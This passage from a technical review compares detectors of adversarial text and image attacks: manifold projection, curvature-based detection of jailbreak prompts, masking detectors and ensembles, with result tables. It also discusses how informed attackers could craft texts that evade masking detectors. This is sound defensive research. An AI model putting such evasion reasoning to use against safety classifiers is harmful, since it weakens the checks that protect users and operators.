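With a connected surface, the defence nearly disappears. Both versions project by random sampling, so the robustness can't come merely from random noise that confuses the attacker. The loss explains little of the difference either. For RoBERTa, the connected surface has a loss only 11% higher, the smallest increase of the three, but accuracy falls the most. The robustness seems to depend on where the projections land. A connected surface can match ordinary reviews almost as well and still include points in the gap between clusters, close to an adversarial review. This supports the idea that many adversarial embeddings lie between clusters, like B.

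Getting closer to the embedding didn't make the defence stronger in other experiments either. Drawing more candidates always allows a closer match, but accuracy under attack peaked at a moderate number for each classifier and then declined slightly. Nguyen and Luu also tried improving each candidate with ten steps of gradient descent. For BERT on IMDB, this gave an accuracy under BERT-Attack of between 26.5% and 33.1%, depending on the step size, compared with 33.7% for plain sampling. With 1,000 texts, the standard error of each figure is about 1.5 percentage points, so only the 26.5% is clearly worse. The closer search brought no benefit, but these results don't show that it generally does harm.

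Nguyen and Luu suggest that a very thorough search reaches improbable values of *z*, whose outputs are close to the adversarial embedding but not on the true manifold. The benefit of searching should also have a limit because the defence only works if the projection moves the embedding, and a perfect reconstruction would return it unchanged, along with its wrong label.

This makes the distance test harder to interpret. If the generator can get close to an adversarial embedding by drawing enough samples, the embedding may lie near an improbable part of the learned surface rather than far from the whole surface. It would then be like the point (14, −1) in the two-dimensional example, which lies on the line of the negative segment but beyond its end. Nguyen and Luu don't report how the gap between adversarial and ordinary distances changes with the number of candidates. If the gap closed as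 the number grew, the adversarial reviews would be improbable rather than off the surface.

### Do text embeddings form a manifold at all?

The claim that data lie on a smooth low-dimensional surface barely constrains a finite dataset unless further conditions are added. *Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) proves that any finite set of points, whatever the distances between them, can be placed on a smooth two-dimensional surface with arbitrarily little relative distortion of those distances. The surface may need many holes and sharp bends. Researchers make the claim testable by limiting properties such as the surface's curvature and reach.

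The reach of a surface is the largest distance within which every point has a single nearest point on the surface, called its projection. In the two-dimensional example the reach is 1, because a point halfway between the two segments is equally close to both. If the reach is very small, a tiny change in a text's embedding can move its projection to a different part of the surface.

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, developed a statistical test for any set of points. For a given point, they count how many others lie within a distance *r* and plot the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of *r*. The slope estimates the local dimension from how quickly the number of neighbours grows, as LID does. On a manifold, the slope should stay constant while *r* is smaller than the reach, so a significant change in slope within that range is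 evidence against a manifold with that reach.

They also test a weaker assumption, that the points form a fibre bundle, which allows small-scale variation around a simpler large-scale shape. On a long, narrow strip, for example, the count grows as it would on a sheet at distances within the strip's width, but as it would along a line at larger distances, so the slope falls from 2 to 1. In a fibre bundle the slope can fall with distance but not rise. If doubling *r* twice raised the count from 10 to 20 and then to 80, the slope would rise from 1 to 2, which would be evidence against a fibre bundle too.

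Robinson and colleagues applied the test to the input embedding of every token in four language models, and in each model found tokens that violated the manifold hypothesis at a significance level of 0.001. The chance columns, calculated for this reference, give the number of such results expected if the hypothesis held for every token and the p-values were uncorrected.

| Model | Tokens | p below 0.001 | By chance | p below 0.0001 | By chance |
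|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 11 | 5 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 15 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 10 | 3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 12 | 5 |

Robinson and colleagues mention accounting for multiple testing but don't explain how. If they corrected for the number of tokens, all the rejections are strong evidence. Otherwise, the total is only slightly above what chance would produce, and many of the listed tokens may be false alarms. Even then, there are two to five times as many very small p-values as expected, so a few tokens in each model probably have irregular surroundings.

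They also find that the estimated dimension varies greatly between tokens. At small distances in GPT-2, a quarter of the tokens have a dimension of 20 or less, and another quarter have a dimension of 531 or more. A single connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, so this is evidence against all tokens lying on one smooth surface. They could still lie on a collection of pieces with different dimensions.

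The test covers single tokens before the first layer, whereas TMD uses one embedding for a whole text after the last layer. Robinson and colleagues prove, however, that irregularities can carry over into a model's output if one collects more than 2*wd*/ℓ output tokens, but no more than *w*. *w* is the number of tokens in the context window, *d* is the dimension of a manifold that contains the token embeddings, and ℓ is the length of each embedding. For Mistral 7B (*w* = 4,096, *d* = 48, ℓ = 4,096), 97 tokens are enough. For GPT-2 (*w* = 1,024, *d* = 389, ℓ = 768), the minimum would be 1,038, which is more than the window holds. With the smaller dimensions estimated at larger distances, all four models meet the condition. The theorem concerns typical transformers and long outputs, so it doesn't establish whether the single vector that a BERT classifier computes for a review lies on a manifold.

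Studies of deeper layers find fewer dimensions. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) examined six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families and estimated that representations occupy only 1% to 3% of the available dimensions, or about 8 to 23 in a 768-dimensional model. Mabrok regards this as compatible with Robinson and colleagues' result, because the layers could organise irregular token embeddings into a smoother shape. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) similarly estimates 20 to 25 dimensions for the path of a model's representations as it reasons. But a low-dimensional surface need not be smooth, or even in one piece. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) assumes, more cautiously, that embeddings lie near a manifold only within small neighbourhoods of similar meaning.

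Detectors can work even if ordinary texts do not form a manifold. MDRE requires ordinary texts to have close neighbours and adversarial texts to lack them, which could be true if the ordinary texts formed irregular clusters. TMD relies more on the geometry, because its generator builds smooth pieces and its projection depends on finding a suitable nearest point. Even so, the learned surface only has to resemble the real distribution closely enough to separate ordinary from adversarial text.

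### Dimension and curvature of prompts

CurvaLID, the detector from Yung and colleagues, also learns what ordinary text looks like before it measures anything, by training a small network on four collections of harmless prompts. Besides local intrinsic dimension, it uses a measure that Yung and colleagues call text curvature, which compares consecutive words. If *u* and *v* are the vectors of two neighbouring words and θ is the angle between them in radians, the curvature is

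θ / (1/‖u‖ + 1/‖v‖).

In geometry, curvature is the change of direction per unit of distance travelled. Yung and colleagues replace that distance with the sum of the vectors' inverse lengths, reasoning that longer vectors tend to belong to words that carry more meaning. Their measure is inspired by curvature but isn't the curvature of a path through the word vectors. For example, two vectors of length 2 at an angle of 60 degrees have a score of 1.05. If both have length 4, the score is 2.09, so longer vectors increase the score even when the angle is the same.

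The test of CurvaLID used 1,200 harmless prompts and 1,319 adversarial ones, which included role-play prompts, altered mathematics problems, and requests with a computer-generated suffix. With RoBERTa's word vectors as input, the average curvature in the network's first layer was 0.63 for harmless prompts and 0.88 for adversarial ones, a difference of 41%. In the word vectors alone, the averages were 4.91 and 5.42, about 10% apart. The network, which had learned the harmless collections, therefore made the difference much larger. Curvature from one layer was 78% accurate by itself. Using curvature together with the intrinsic dimension, the detector caught every adversarial prompt and wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless ones.

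The full detector trains its final classifier on both adversarial and harmless prompts. To test the off-manifold premise more directly, Yung and colleagues replaced this classifier with outlier detection methods that need no adversarial examples. One of these, local outlier factor, compares the density of points around a prompt with the density around its neighbours. It caught 84.0% of adversarial prompts and wrongly flagged 4.7% of harmless ones. Another, isolation forest, measures how easily random cuts separate a point from the rest. It caught 90.2% and wrongly flagged 9.0%. Adversarial prompts can therefore be detected to a fair degree even without adversarial examples to train on.

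The adversarial prompts could still stand out because they come from unfamiliar collections. Yung and colleagues partly checked this by training the full detector on only two of the harmless collections and testing it on the other two. The detector still caught all the adversarial prompts, but the false positive rate rose from 1.6% to 5.9%, and to 8.1% for one of the new collections. Unfamiliarity explains some of the false alarms, though most harmless prompts from a new source passed.

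CurvaLID's results in other languages are less convincing. It caught 99.3% of adversarial prompts in nine languages, including Chinese, Arabic and Swahili, but the harmless prompts in the comparison came from the same four English collections. Yung and colleagues report no results for harmless prompts in the nine languages, so the detector may have flagged the adversarial prompts only because they weren't in English.

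## Finding the replaced words by masking them

An attack that replaces words leaves traces in the text as well as in its representation. The new words may be rare or out of place, and the wrong label may depend on only a few of them. Some detectors therefore look for odd words, or for words whose removal changes the classifier's label, without measuring how far the text is from ordinary text. They detect the standard attacks about as well as detectors that measure this distance, so good detection alone can't show that adversarial texts lie off the manifold.

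### Rare synonyms

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues found in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) that attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. Their detector, FGWS, reverses this by replacing each rare word with its most common near-synonym from WordNet or a set of word vectors. It then checks how far the classifier's confidence in its original answer falls. Liu and colleagues later compared FGWS with MDRE.

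For example, PWWS turned "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" into "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy". A RoBERTa classifier labeled the original positive with 99.9% confidence and the new version negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS changed the two rare words back to "smart" and "sweet", which restored the positive label.

A word that PWWS replaced in IMDB reviews typically occurred about 1,000 times in the training data and its substitute about 150 times, by this reference's conversion of the published averages (excluding substitutes that never occurred there). When Mozes and colleagues picked both the words and their synonyms at random, the drop was larger, from about 2,000 to about 80. Common words tend to have rarer synonyms, so rare wording is a by-product of using a synonym list and doesn't explain why the classifier makes a mistake. FGWS also checks whether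 the classifier's answer depends on the rare words. It detected 76% of the IMDB reviews and 66% of the SST-2 sentences that PWWS altered, with false positive rates of 9% and 11%.

An attacker could avoid rare words. Mozes and colleagues tried limiting the attacks to substitutes as common as the original words, but this left so few candidates that the attacks became much weaker. They left open whether FGWS would detect the attacks that still succeeded. Results on BAE partly answer this, because BAE chooses words that a language model expects in the context. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, FGWS had an AUROC of 0.91 against PWWS but only 0.70 to 0.72 against BAE.

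### Masking a word and refilling it

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, assume that adversarial examples lie off the manifold of normal text. Their detector, MLMD, uses a masked language model, which is trained to fill in hidden words.

1. Hide one word of the text behind a mask symbol.
2. Ask the language model for the three most probable words in that position, and make three new texts from them.
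3. Do the same for every other word, and classify all the new texts.
4. Compute the share of new texts that keep the original text's label. Flag the original if the share is below a threshold.

The altered film review above has seven words, so MLMD would make 21 new texts. Suppose the label returns to "positive" whenever one of the two replaced words is refilled, and otherwise stays "negative". Then 15 of the 21 texts keep the "negative" label, which gives a score of 0.71. An ordinary review usually scores close to 1.

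Zhang and colleagues explain this geometrically. They assume that a masked language model has learned the shape of the manifold from training on large amounts of ordinary text. Masking a word moves a text away from its current position, and refilling the word projects the text onto the manifold. A normal text returns to where it was, while an adversarial text moves from off the manifold onto it, which often changes its label. Nguyen and Luu's defence also projects texts onto a learned manifold, but it moves a text's representation without changing its words.

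The experiments covered three datasets, four types of classifier and four attacks, two of which misspell words instead of replacing them. For each of the 48 combinations, Zhang and colleagues used 500 normal texts and their adversarial versions. The table gives detection accuracy for a BERT classifier of AG-News stories. WDR, another detector, removes one word at a time and trains a classifier on how the victim model's scores change.

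| Attack | FGWS | WDR | MLMD | MLMD without refilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 89.1% | 96.4% | 95.9% | 93.1% |
| TextFooler | 87.8% | 97.0% | 98.3% | 96.1% |
| TextBugger (misspellings) | – | 93.7% | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | – | 90.7% | 93.8% | 89.3% |

MLMD and WDR also performed similarly on IMDB reviews with BERT, but MLMD did clearly better with older types of classifier. Short texts were harder again. On SST-2 sentences that TextFooler had altered, MLMD's accuracy ranged from 83% to 90%, depending on the classifier.

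MLMD takes a lot of computation because it makes three new texts for every word. An IMDB review of average length, 215 words, requires 645 runs of the classifier. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes a version called GradMLMD, which masks only 30% of the words and so requires 195 runs for the same review. It uses gradients to choose the words that most affect the classifier's prediction, so it needs access to the classifier's internals. In 43 of the 48 combinations, GradMLMD's F1 was at most half a percentage point below MLMD's.

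### Does refilling return a text to the manifold?

Most of MLMD's success doesn't depend on refilling the masked words. Without refilling, the detector leaves the mask symbol in place, which, according to the premise, should keep the text off the manifold. When Zhang and colleagues tested this on AG-News, accuracy fell by 1 to 5 percentage points, with an average of 2.9 across 16 combinations of classifier and attack. The same change lowered GradMLMD's F1 by an average of 3.6 points on AG-News and IMDB.

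Zhang and colleagues take the loss as confirmation that refilling projects texts onto the manifold. But refilling could help for simpler reasons. The mask symbol is unfamiliar to a classifier trained on complete texts, so leaving it in may disrupt the classification of normal texts too. Three refills per word also give a finer score than one masked text.

Another difficulty for the projection account is that MLMD refills one word at a time, so if an attacker has replaced ten words, every new text still contains at least nine of them. Such a text seems unlikely to be back on the manifold of ordinary language. Masking and refilling several words at once should come closer to a real projection, but a detector that did this was usually less accurate than GradMLMD. A plausible explanation, given in the paper, is that filling several gaps at once is harder for a language model.

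The analysis behind GradMLMD used AG-News stories that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT. On average, 46% of the words in these stories could be refilled in all three ways without changing the label, while for the other 54% at least one refill changed it. (The published figure is the lower of the shares for altered and normal stories. Normal stories rarely change label, so the lower share is that of the altered ones.) TextFooler usually replaces far fewer than 54% of the words; in Jin and colleagues' tests on short film reviews, it replaced about one in six. Refilling words the attacker had not touched must therefore often have changed the label.

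We would expect this if the text were so close to the decision boundary that almost any change could push it back across, but not if MLMD worked by removing the words that had pushed the text off the manifold. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that TextFooler's examples are easy to detect because they lie close to the boundary.

### Words that look replaced

RTD-Guard, Zhu and colleagues' 2026 detector, chooses the words to mask by how odd they look in context. It uses ELECTRA, a language model whose pre-training resembles the detection of word-level attacks. During this training, a small network called the generator fills masked positions with plausible words, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to judge for every token whether the generator replaced it. RTD-Guard uses the discriminator without further training:

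1. Ask the discriminator for the probability that each token is a replacement.
2. Mask the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
3. Run the victim model on the original text and on the masked one.
4. Take the squared change in the victim's confidence in its original answer as the suspicion score.

The default threshold is 0.09, which corresponds to a change in confidence of 0.3. If the confidence in a wrong label drops from 0.63 to 0.02, the score is 0.61 squared, or 0.37, and RTD-Guard flags the text. Squaring doesn't affect how texts rank by the size of the change, but it discards its direction, so a normal text would also be flagged if masking raised the classifier's confidence from 0.6 to 0.95.

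Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard on Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, with BERT as the victim model. The table gives the AUROCs, where RDE is Yoo and colleagues' density detector.

| Dataset and attack | Perplexity | FGWS | RDE | RTD-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, TextFooler | 0.886 | 0.842 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| AG-News, PWWS | 0.869 | 0.910 | 0.956 | 0.983 |
| AG-News, BAE | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.953 | 0.978 |
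| AG-News, TF-adj | 0.659 | 0.729 | 0.954 | 0.975 |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 0.751 | 0.873 | 0.966 | 0.983 |
| IMDB, PWWS | 0.695 | 0.908 | 0.945 | 0.980 |
| IMDB, BAE | 0.650 | 0.709 | 0.956 | 0.981 |
| IMDB, TF-adj | 0.685 | 0.784 | 0.980 | 0.965 |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 0.768 | 0.876 | 0.963 | 0.985 |
| Yelp, PWWS | 0.748 | 0.910 | 0.944 | 0.986 |
| Yelp, BAE | 0.665 | 0.703 | 0.953 | 0.983 |
| Yelp, TF-adj | 0.627 | 0.823 | 0.949 | 0.989 |

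RTD-Guard beats RDE in 11 of the 12 rows, although it needs neither the victim model's internals nor examples of attacks. It is also faster, processing 2,444 news stories in 35 seconds, compared with 64 for RDE and 384 for WDR. However, Zhu and colleagues left out SST-2, which has the shortest texts in the benchmark and is the dataset on which RDE had performed worst. Masking five tokens of a 20-word sentence removes about a quarter of it, which could change the classification of many normal sentences too.

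The results also bear on MLMD's claim about refilling. Zhu and colleagues compared four ways of treating the five suspicious tokens on AG-News: masking them, deleting them, replacing them with a symbol for unknown words, and refilling them with a language model. Refilling makes the text natural again, but its AUROC was 0.967 to 0.980, slightly below the 0.975 to 0.984 of plain masking.

In one of their examples, masking fewer than half of the replaced words was enough to correct the classification. TextFooler had replaced 11 words in a story about an Olympic cycling medal, and BERT classified the result as science and technology with a confidence of 0.63. RTD-Guard masked five of the replacements and left the other six, including "gold decorating" for "gold medal" and "routing bicycles" for "road cycling". BERT then classified the story as sport again, with a confidence of 0.98.

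### What perplexity misses

Perplexity is the weakest detector in most rows of the table, and it does little better than chance against BAE and TF-adj. This is evidence against the claim that an adversarial text as a whole is improbable as language, but much weaker evidence against the claim that it contains improbable words, because perplexity averages over all the words.

In an invented example, a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts a word, averages 4 per word in ordinary reviews, and the averages for individual reviews have a standard deviation of 0.4. An attack replaces 12 of a review's 200 words, and each replacement raises the loss at its position by 5. The loss at those 12 positions is more than double the average, but the review's average rises by only 0.3. If the review averages are normally distributed, detection by perplexity would have an AUROC of about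 0.70, similar to its results on IMDB.

A detector that examines each word in context avoids this dilution. ELECTRA is also well suited to detecting BAE's replacements, because its generator and BAE both choose replacements with a masked language model. ELECTRA may therefore detect replaced words even in text that looks ordinary on average.

But RTD-Guard's results don't establish this, because its score depends both on which words look odd and on how the classifier's output changes when they are masked. Zhu and colleagues don't report how well ELECTRA's probabilities alone detect attacks, or how well RTD-Guard works when it masks five random tokens instead. If the probabilities alone reached an AUROC near 0.98, the texts would be clearly abnormal as language. If masking random tokens worked almost as well as masking the odd words, RTD-Guard would mainly be detecting texts near the classifier's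 decision boundary.

The RTD-Guard paper compares ELECTRA's choices with those of GradMask, a detector that masks the words with the largest gradients. GradMask gets worse when it masks more words, because the words that matter most to the classifier in a normal review are often the ones that express the opinion, and masking them can change the classification. The oddest tokens in a normal text are usually names, rare words or connectives, so RTD-Guard can mask several of them without changing the classification much. This is a good reason to mask odd words, even if oddness alone would be a poor detector.

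### Embeddings that move too easily

Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, included a random control. GPS masks up to 20 words, one at a time, and measures how far each mask moves the text's last-layer representation. The distance is one minus the cosine similarity between the representations before and after masking. Tuck and Verma tested RoBERTa and DeBERTa classifiers on AG-News, IMDB and Yelp, with adversarial texts from TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug.

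When the words were chosen by gradient, masking one moved the representations of normal texts by 0.014 on average and those of adversarial texts by 0.028. The mean ratio across experiments was 1.93, compared with 1.88 when the words were chosen at random. Adversarial representations therefore seem to be unstable in general, even when the masked word may be one that the attacker had not replaced. The random-word control is less strict for AG-News, where 20 words make up nearly half of an average story and probably include many of the replaced ones.

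Adversarial texts could be unstable in this way because they are near the decision boundary, even if they are still on the manifold. A text between two classes may move a lot when one piece of evidence is removed, while a text deep inside a class has other evidence to keep it in place. Tuck and Verma start from this idea and regard their result as extending instability near the boundary from labels to representations. Comparing adversarial texts with normal texts classified with the same confidence could show whether adversarial texts are unstable for any further reason.

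GPS gives a small neural network two numbers for each masked word, the movement that masking it caused and the word's importance, and trains the network on normal and adversarial texts. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 97% when gradients were used to choose the words to mask, and was lower in every setting, at 61% to 94%, when the words were chosen at random. Tuck and Verma conclude that finding the words the attacker changed helps detection.

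The gradients also depend on the classifier's confidence. GPS computes the gradient of the loss for the predicted label, −ln p, where p is the confidence. With two labels, the size of this gradient is (1 − p) times the size of the gradient of the difference between the two label scores. This factor is 0.01 at a confidence of 0.99 but 0.43 at a confidence of 0.57. Texts near the decision boundary therefore tend to have much larger importance values, whichever words the attacker replaced. In the random version, every selected word has an importance of 1, so the values contain no information about confidence. The higher accuracy with gradients may come partly from better-chosen words and partly from the information about confidence.

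Tuck and Verma also tested GPS on attacks it was not trained on, which Liu and colleagues did not do for MDRE. The table gives F1 scores on IMDB and Yelp.

| Trained on | Tested on TextFooler | Tested on BERT-Attack | Tested on DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.904 | 0.839 | 0.915 |
| BERT-Attack | 0.875 | 0.844 | 0.862 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.875 | 0.649 | 0.943 |

GPS transfers well between the two attacks that replace whole words. But a detector trained on DeepWordBug's misspellings does poorly on BERT-Attack, with an F1 of only 0.649. That is 0.195 lower than the F1 of a detector trained on BERT-Attack itself. It is also lower than the 0.667 that flagging every text would give on equal numbers of normal and adversarial texts.

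Tuck and Verma attribute the drop to DeepWordBug being a weaker attack, since detectors that learn from strong attacks transfer better to weak ones. Another possibility is that the network learns something specific to misspellings. On IMDB, GPS detects DeepWordBug with 93% to 94% accuracy even when it masks random words, compared with 61% to 74% for BERT-Attack. For the word-level attacks, detection tends to be more accurate when the method of choosing words to mask ranks the replaced words higher, with rank correlations of 0.52 and 0.66, but DeepWordBug shows no such relationship.

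GPS transferred better between datasets. A detector trained on Yelp had an F1 of 0.883 on Yelp and 0.878 on IMDB, while one trained on IMDB had 0.902 on IMDB and 0.855 on Yelp. GPS therefore doesn't seem to rely much on features specific to one collection of reviews.

### How much is careless editing?

Many standard attacks produce bad English. Morris and colleagues ran a grammar checker on altered reviews and found that half of those altered by TextFooler contained more errors than the originals. People rarely make some of these errors. In 3,115 altered texts from two attacks, "a" or "an" appeared before a plural noun 294 times, compared with 20 times in the originals. The attacks can also change the meaning, as when TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

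Morris and colleagues removed their stricter rules from TF-adj one at a time to separate the rules' effects. The table shows how often each version of the attack fooled BERT. The last dataset consists of single sentences from film reviews.

| Version of the attack | IMDB | Yelp | Film review sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| TF-adj, all stricter rules | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
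| TF-adj without the grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| TF-adj without the sentence similarity limit | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| TF-adj without the word similarity limit | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |

The grammar checker hardly affects the success rate once the other rules are in place. An attacker can therefore avoid most grammatical errors and still succeed almost as often, so a detector that relied on those errors would catch only careless attackers. Without loose synonyms, however, the attack fails on most texts, and a more thorough search doesn't make up for the loss. With all the stricter rules, a genetic algorithm fooled BERT on 12.0% of the film review sentences instead of 10.6%, but needed 4,432 queries per text instead of 27.

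Stricter rules also make the attacks harder to notice. Human judges distinguished real sentences from altered ones with 69.2% accuracy for TextFooler and 58.8% for TF-adj. If the judges' impressions followed normal distributions with equal spread, these accuracies would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.76 and 0.62. Perplexity's results are similar, which suggests that it detects edits about as well as these judges did.

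The success of RTD-Guard and RDE can't be due only to bad English, because both still do well against TF-adj, which edits more carefully. RTD-Guard scores between 0.965 and 0.989 on the three datasets, and RDE between 0.949 and 0.980. Perplexity does much worse against TF-adj, falling from 0.886 to 0.659 on AG-News.

However, TF-adj doesn't clearly separate the alternatives, because it probably succeeds mainly on texts the classifier was already unsure about. Its stricter rules remove odd wording but leave texts near the decision boundary, where both RDE and the masking detectors have an advantage. A better test would apply the strict rules and also continue the search until the classifier is confident in the wrong label. Such examples may be scarce, but they would have neither the odd wording nor the closeness to the boundary that these detectors could be relying on.

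Careless attacks are still worth catching in some settings. Morris and colleagues point out that people who share illegal files may know that someone has altered the text and not mind. Their attacks have to get past a filter without necessarily looking natural to a reader.

### Confident mistakes and informed attackers

None of the papers on MLMD, GradMLMD, RTD-Guard and GPS reports a test on far-boundary examples. This is a serious omission because much of the evidence points to nearness to the boundary. Yin and colleagues' results for ADDMU suggest that masking can still work on such examples, but ADDMU masks 10% to 40% of the tokens at once.

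A hypothetical example shows why the number of masked words matters. Suppose an attacker has replaced three words, and each replacement raises the wrong label's score by 2 relative to the correct label's. If the wrong label leads by 0.3, the classifier's confidence in it is 0.57, and removing any one of the three words restores the correct label. If the attacker has continued until the lead is 3, the confidence is 0.95. Removing one word still leaves a lead of 1, so the label stays wrong and MLMD, which changes one word at a time, would miss the attack. Masking all three words would put the wrong label 3 behind and reduce the confidence in it to 0.05. RTD-Guard would therefore give this text a higher score than the first, provided that ELECTRA ranked the three words among the five oddest.

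The four papers also don't test informed attackers, who know the detector and try to fool both it and the classifier. Zhang and colleagues argue that such an attacker would need a text that stays on the manifold when the language model refills its words, and that this conflicts with fooling the classifier. The GradMLMD paper repeats the argument, but it is circular because it assumes that the classifier makes no mistakes on the manifold. The attacker only needs a text whose wrong label stays the same when the language model refills any one word, and the example above shows how a text with three odd words could meet this condition.

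## Other ways of combining detectors, and attackers who know them

Combining models or scores has brought only modest gains so far. MDRE's four models together beat the best single one by at most 2.4 percentage points, and ADDMU's combined score sometimes did worse than the better of its two parts. Other researchers have tried different combinations, mostly for images. An ensemble gains less when its members make the same mistakes, and an attacker who knows the ensemble will look for those mistakes.

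### Independent and shared errors

Suppose three detectors each catch 80% of adversarial texts and wrongly flag 10% of normal ones. If their errors are independent, knowing that one detector got a text wrong tells us nothing about the other two. The probability that at least two of the three catch an adversarial text is then

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896,

and the probability that at least two wrongly flag a normal text is 0.1³ + 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 0.028. A majority vote therefore catches more attacks than any single member and raises fewer false alarms. If the three detectors always give the same verdict, voting changes nothing.

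Real detectors fall somewhere in between. The middle column of the table shows the case where the three detectors always agree on a random half of the texts and judge the other half independently, so each pair has a correlation of 0.5.

| Rule | Independent errors | Half shared | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, attacks caught | 89.6% | 84.8% | 80% |
| Majority vote, false alarms | 2.8% | 6.4% | 10% |
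| Any one detector is enough, attacks caught | 99.2% | 89.6% | 80% |
| Any one detector is enough, false alarms | 27.1% | 18.6% | 10% |

An ensemble that flags a text whenever any one of its detectors flags it will catch the most attacks, but it will also raise many more false alarms. A higher detection rate alone therefore doesn't show that an ensemble is better.

If detectors made independent errors, a majority vote of enough of them would almost never be wrong. In the half-shared case, the detectors act as a single detector on half the texts, so a majority vote can never catch more than 90% of attacks or get below 5% false alarms, no matter how many detectors vote. Making the detectors different from each other can therefore matter more than adding more of them.

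### Networks trained to disagree

Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, made disagreement part of the training. They trained five image classifiers together to label ordinary images correctly and to disagree about images with added random noise. For an image x with correct label y, the training minimises

J = −(1/N) Σ ln pₙ(y | x) + λ × (average of pₙ(x̃) · pₘ(x̃) over all pairs of networks),

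where N is the number of networks, pₙ is network n's vector of class probabilities, x̃ is the noisy image and λ sets how much disagreement counts. If two networks both give two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their product is 0.82. If they prefer opposite classes, it is 0.18. The second term penalises agreement even on the correct label, so the networks learn to react differently once an image leaves the training distribution.

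To detect an attack, each network ranks the labels, giving 0 to the most probable, 1 to the next, and so on. The ensemble adds up the ranks for each label and takes the lowest total as its measure of disagreement. Suppose three networks rank "7" first, one ranks it second and one third, and no other label has a lower total. The disagreement is 3, above the threshold of 2 that Bagnall and colleagues used for handwritten digits, so the ensemble flags the image.

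On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the ensemble detected 68.1% of images from Carlini and Wagner's attack and 42.6% of those from DeepFool, and wrongly flagged 4.6% of ordinary images. But it flagged 39.2% of images with harmless random noise, although it could classify 76.9% of the noisy images correctly. Training had made the networks' outputs differ on any unfamiliar image, so the ensemble is closer to a detector of out-of-distribution images than of attacks.

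Bagnall and colleagues also tested attacks designed to make the networks agree as well as to cause a wrong label. For the basic iterative method on CIFAR-10, this lowered the detection rate from 48.8% to 27.1%, and the ensemble classified only 26.4% of the altered images correctly. Putting more weight on agreement lowered the detection rate to 7.9%, but the ensemble then classified 57.0% of the images correctly. The training had made the attacker's two aims conflict, but the attacks still achieved both on many images.

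### Several descriptions of one label

In an ordinary ensemble, the networks often differ only in their random starting weights, and an image that fools one tends to fool the others. Shalev, Adi and Keshet (2018), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations*, tried to reduce these shared errors by giving each member something different to predict. Their classifier has five predictors that share most of one network. Each predictor outputs a vector, rather than class probabilities, and this vector should match a word embedding of the label's name, such as "truck". The five embeddings come from different text collections or training methods, so the target vector for "truck" differs between predictors.

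The system classifies an image by picking the label whose five embeddings are closest overall, by cosine distance, to the five predictors' outputs. It flags the image as an attack unless all five predictors, each on its own, would choose the same label.

Shalev and colleagues tested this on photographs from 645 classes of the ImageNet collection, using adversarial images made to fool another network. Their classifier caught 62.0% of the adversarial images, compared with 43.9% for an ensemble of five ordinary classifiers, but it also rejected more normal images (15.2% compared with 11.7%). When they set both systems to reject 3% of normal images, using different targets nearly doubled the detection rate, from 15.4% to 28.6%, but the better system still missed more than 70% of the attacks.

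The benefit depended on using the disagreement. When Shalev and colleagues tried the score they use for out-of-distribution images, which is based on the lengths of the output vectors, their classifier had an AUROC of 0.896, barely above the ordinary ensemble's 0.887. Comparing labels would also have beaten MDRE's distances on word-level attacks.

### Three scores for one network

*Unity is strength* (Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues, 2021) combines different scores instead of different classifiers. Its detector, ENAD, computes three scores from an image's representation at each of four layers of one network: local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), Mahalanobis distance, and the score of a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal data. A logistic regression combines the twelve scores into a probability that the image is adversarial.

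Mahalanobis distance and the one-class score caught many of the same adversarial images, but each caught a substantial number that the other missed. ENAD had the highest AUROC in 22 of 24 combinations of network, dataset and attack, including one tie. But by this reference's calculation, its lead over the best single score was small, averaging 0.010 and never exceeding 0.041.

Those results come from regressions trained and tested on the same attack. Craighero and colleagues also trained everything on FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, and tested it on the other three attacks. The table gives the AUROCs for one network, a DenseNet, on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes.

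| Trained on | Tested on | LID | Mahalanobis | One-class | ENAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same attack | BIM | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Same attack | DeepFool | 0.701 | 0.785 | 0.793 | 0.831 |
| Same attack | Carlini and Wagner | 0.728 | 0.869 | 0.890 | 0.922 |
| FGSM | BIM | 0.315 | 0.981 | 0.958 | 0.603 |
| FGSM | DeepFool | 0.703 | 0.768 | 0.775 | 0.792 |
| FGSM | Carlini and Wagner | 0.726 | 0.821 | 0.846 | 0.847 |

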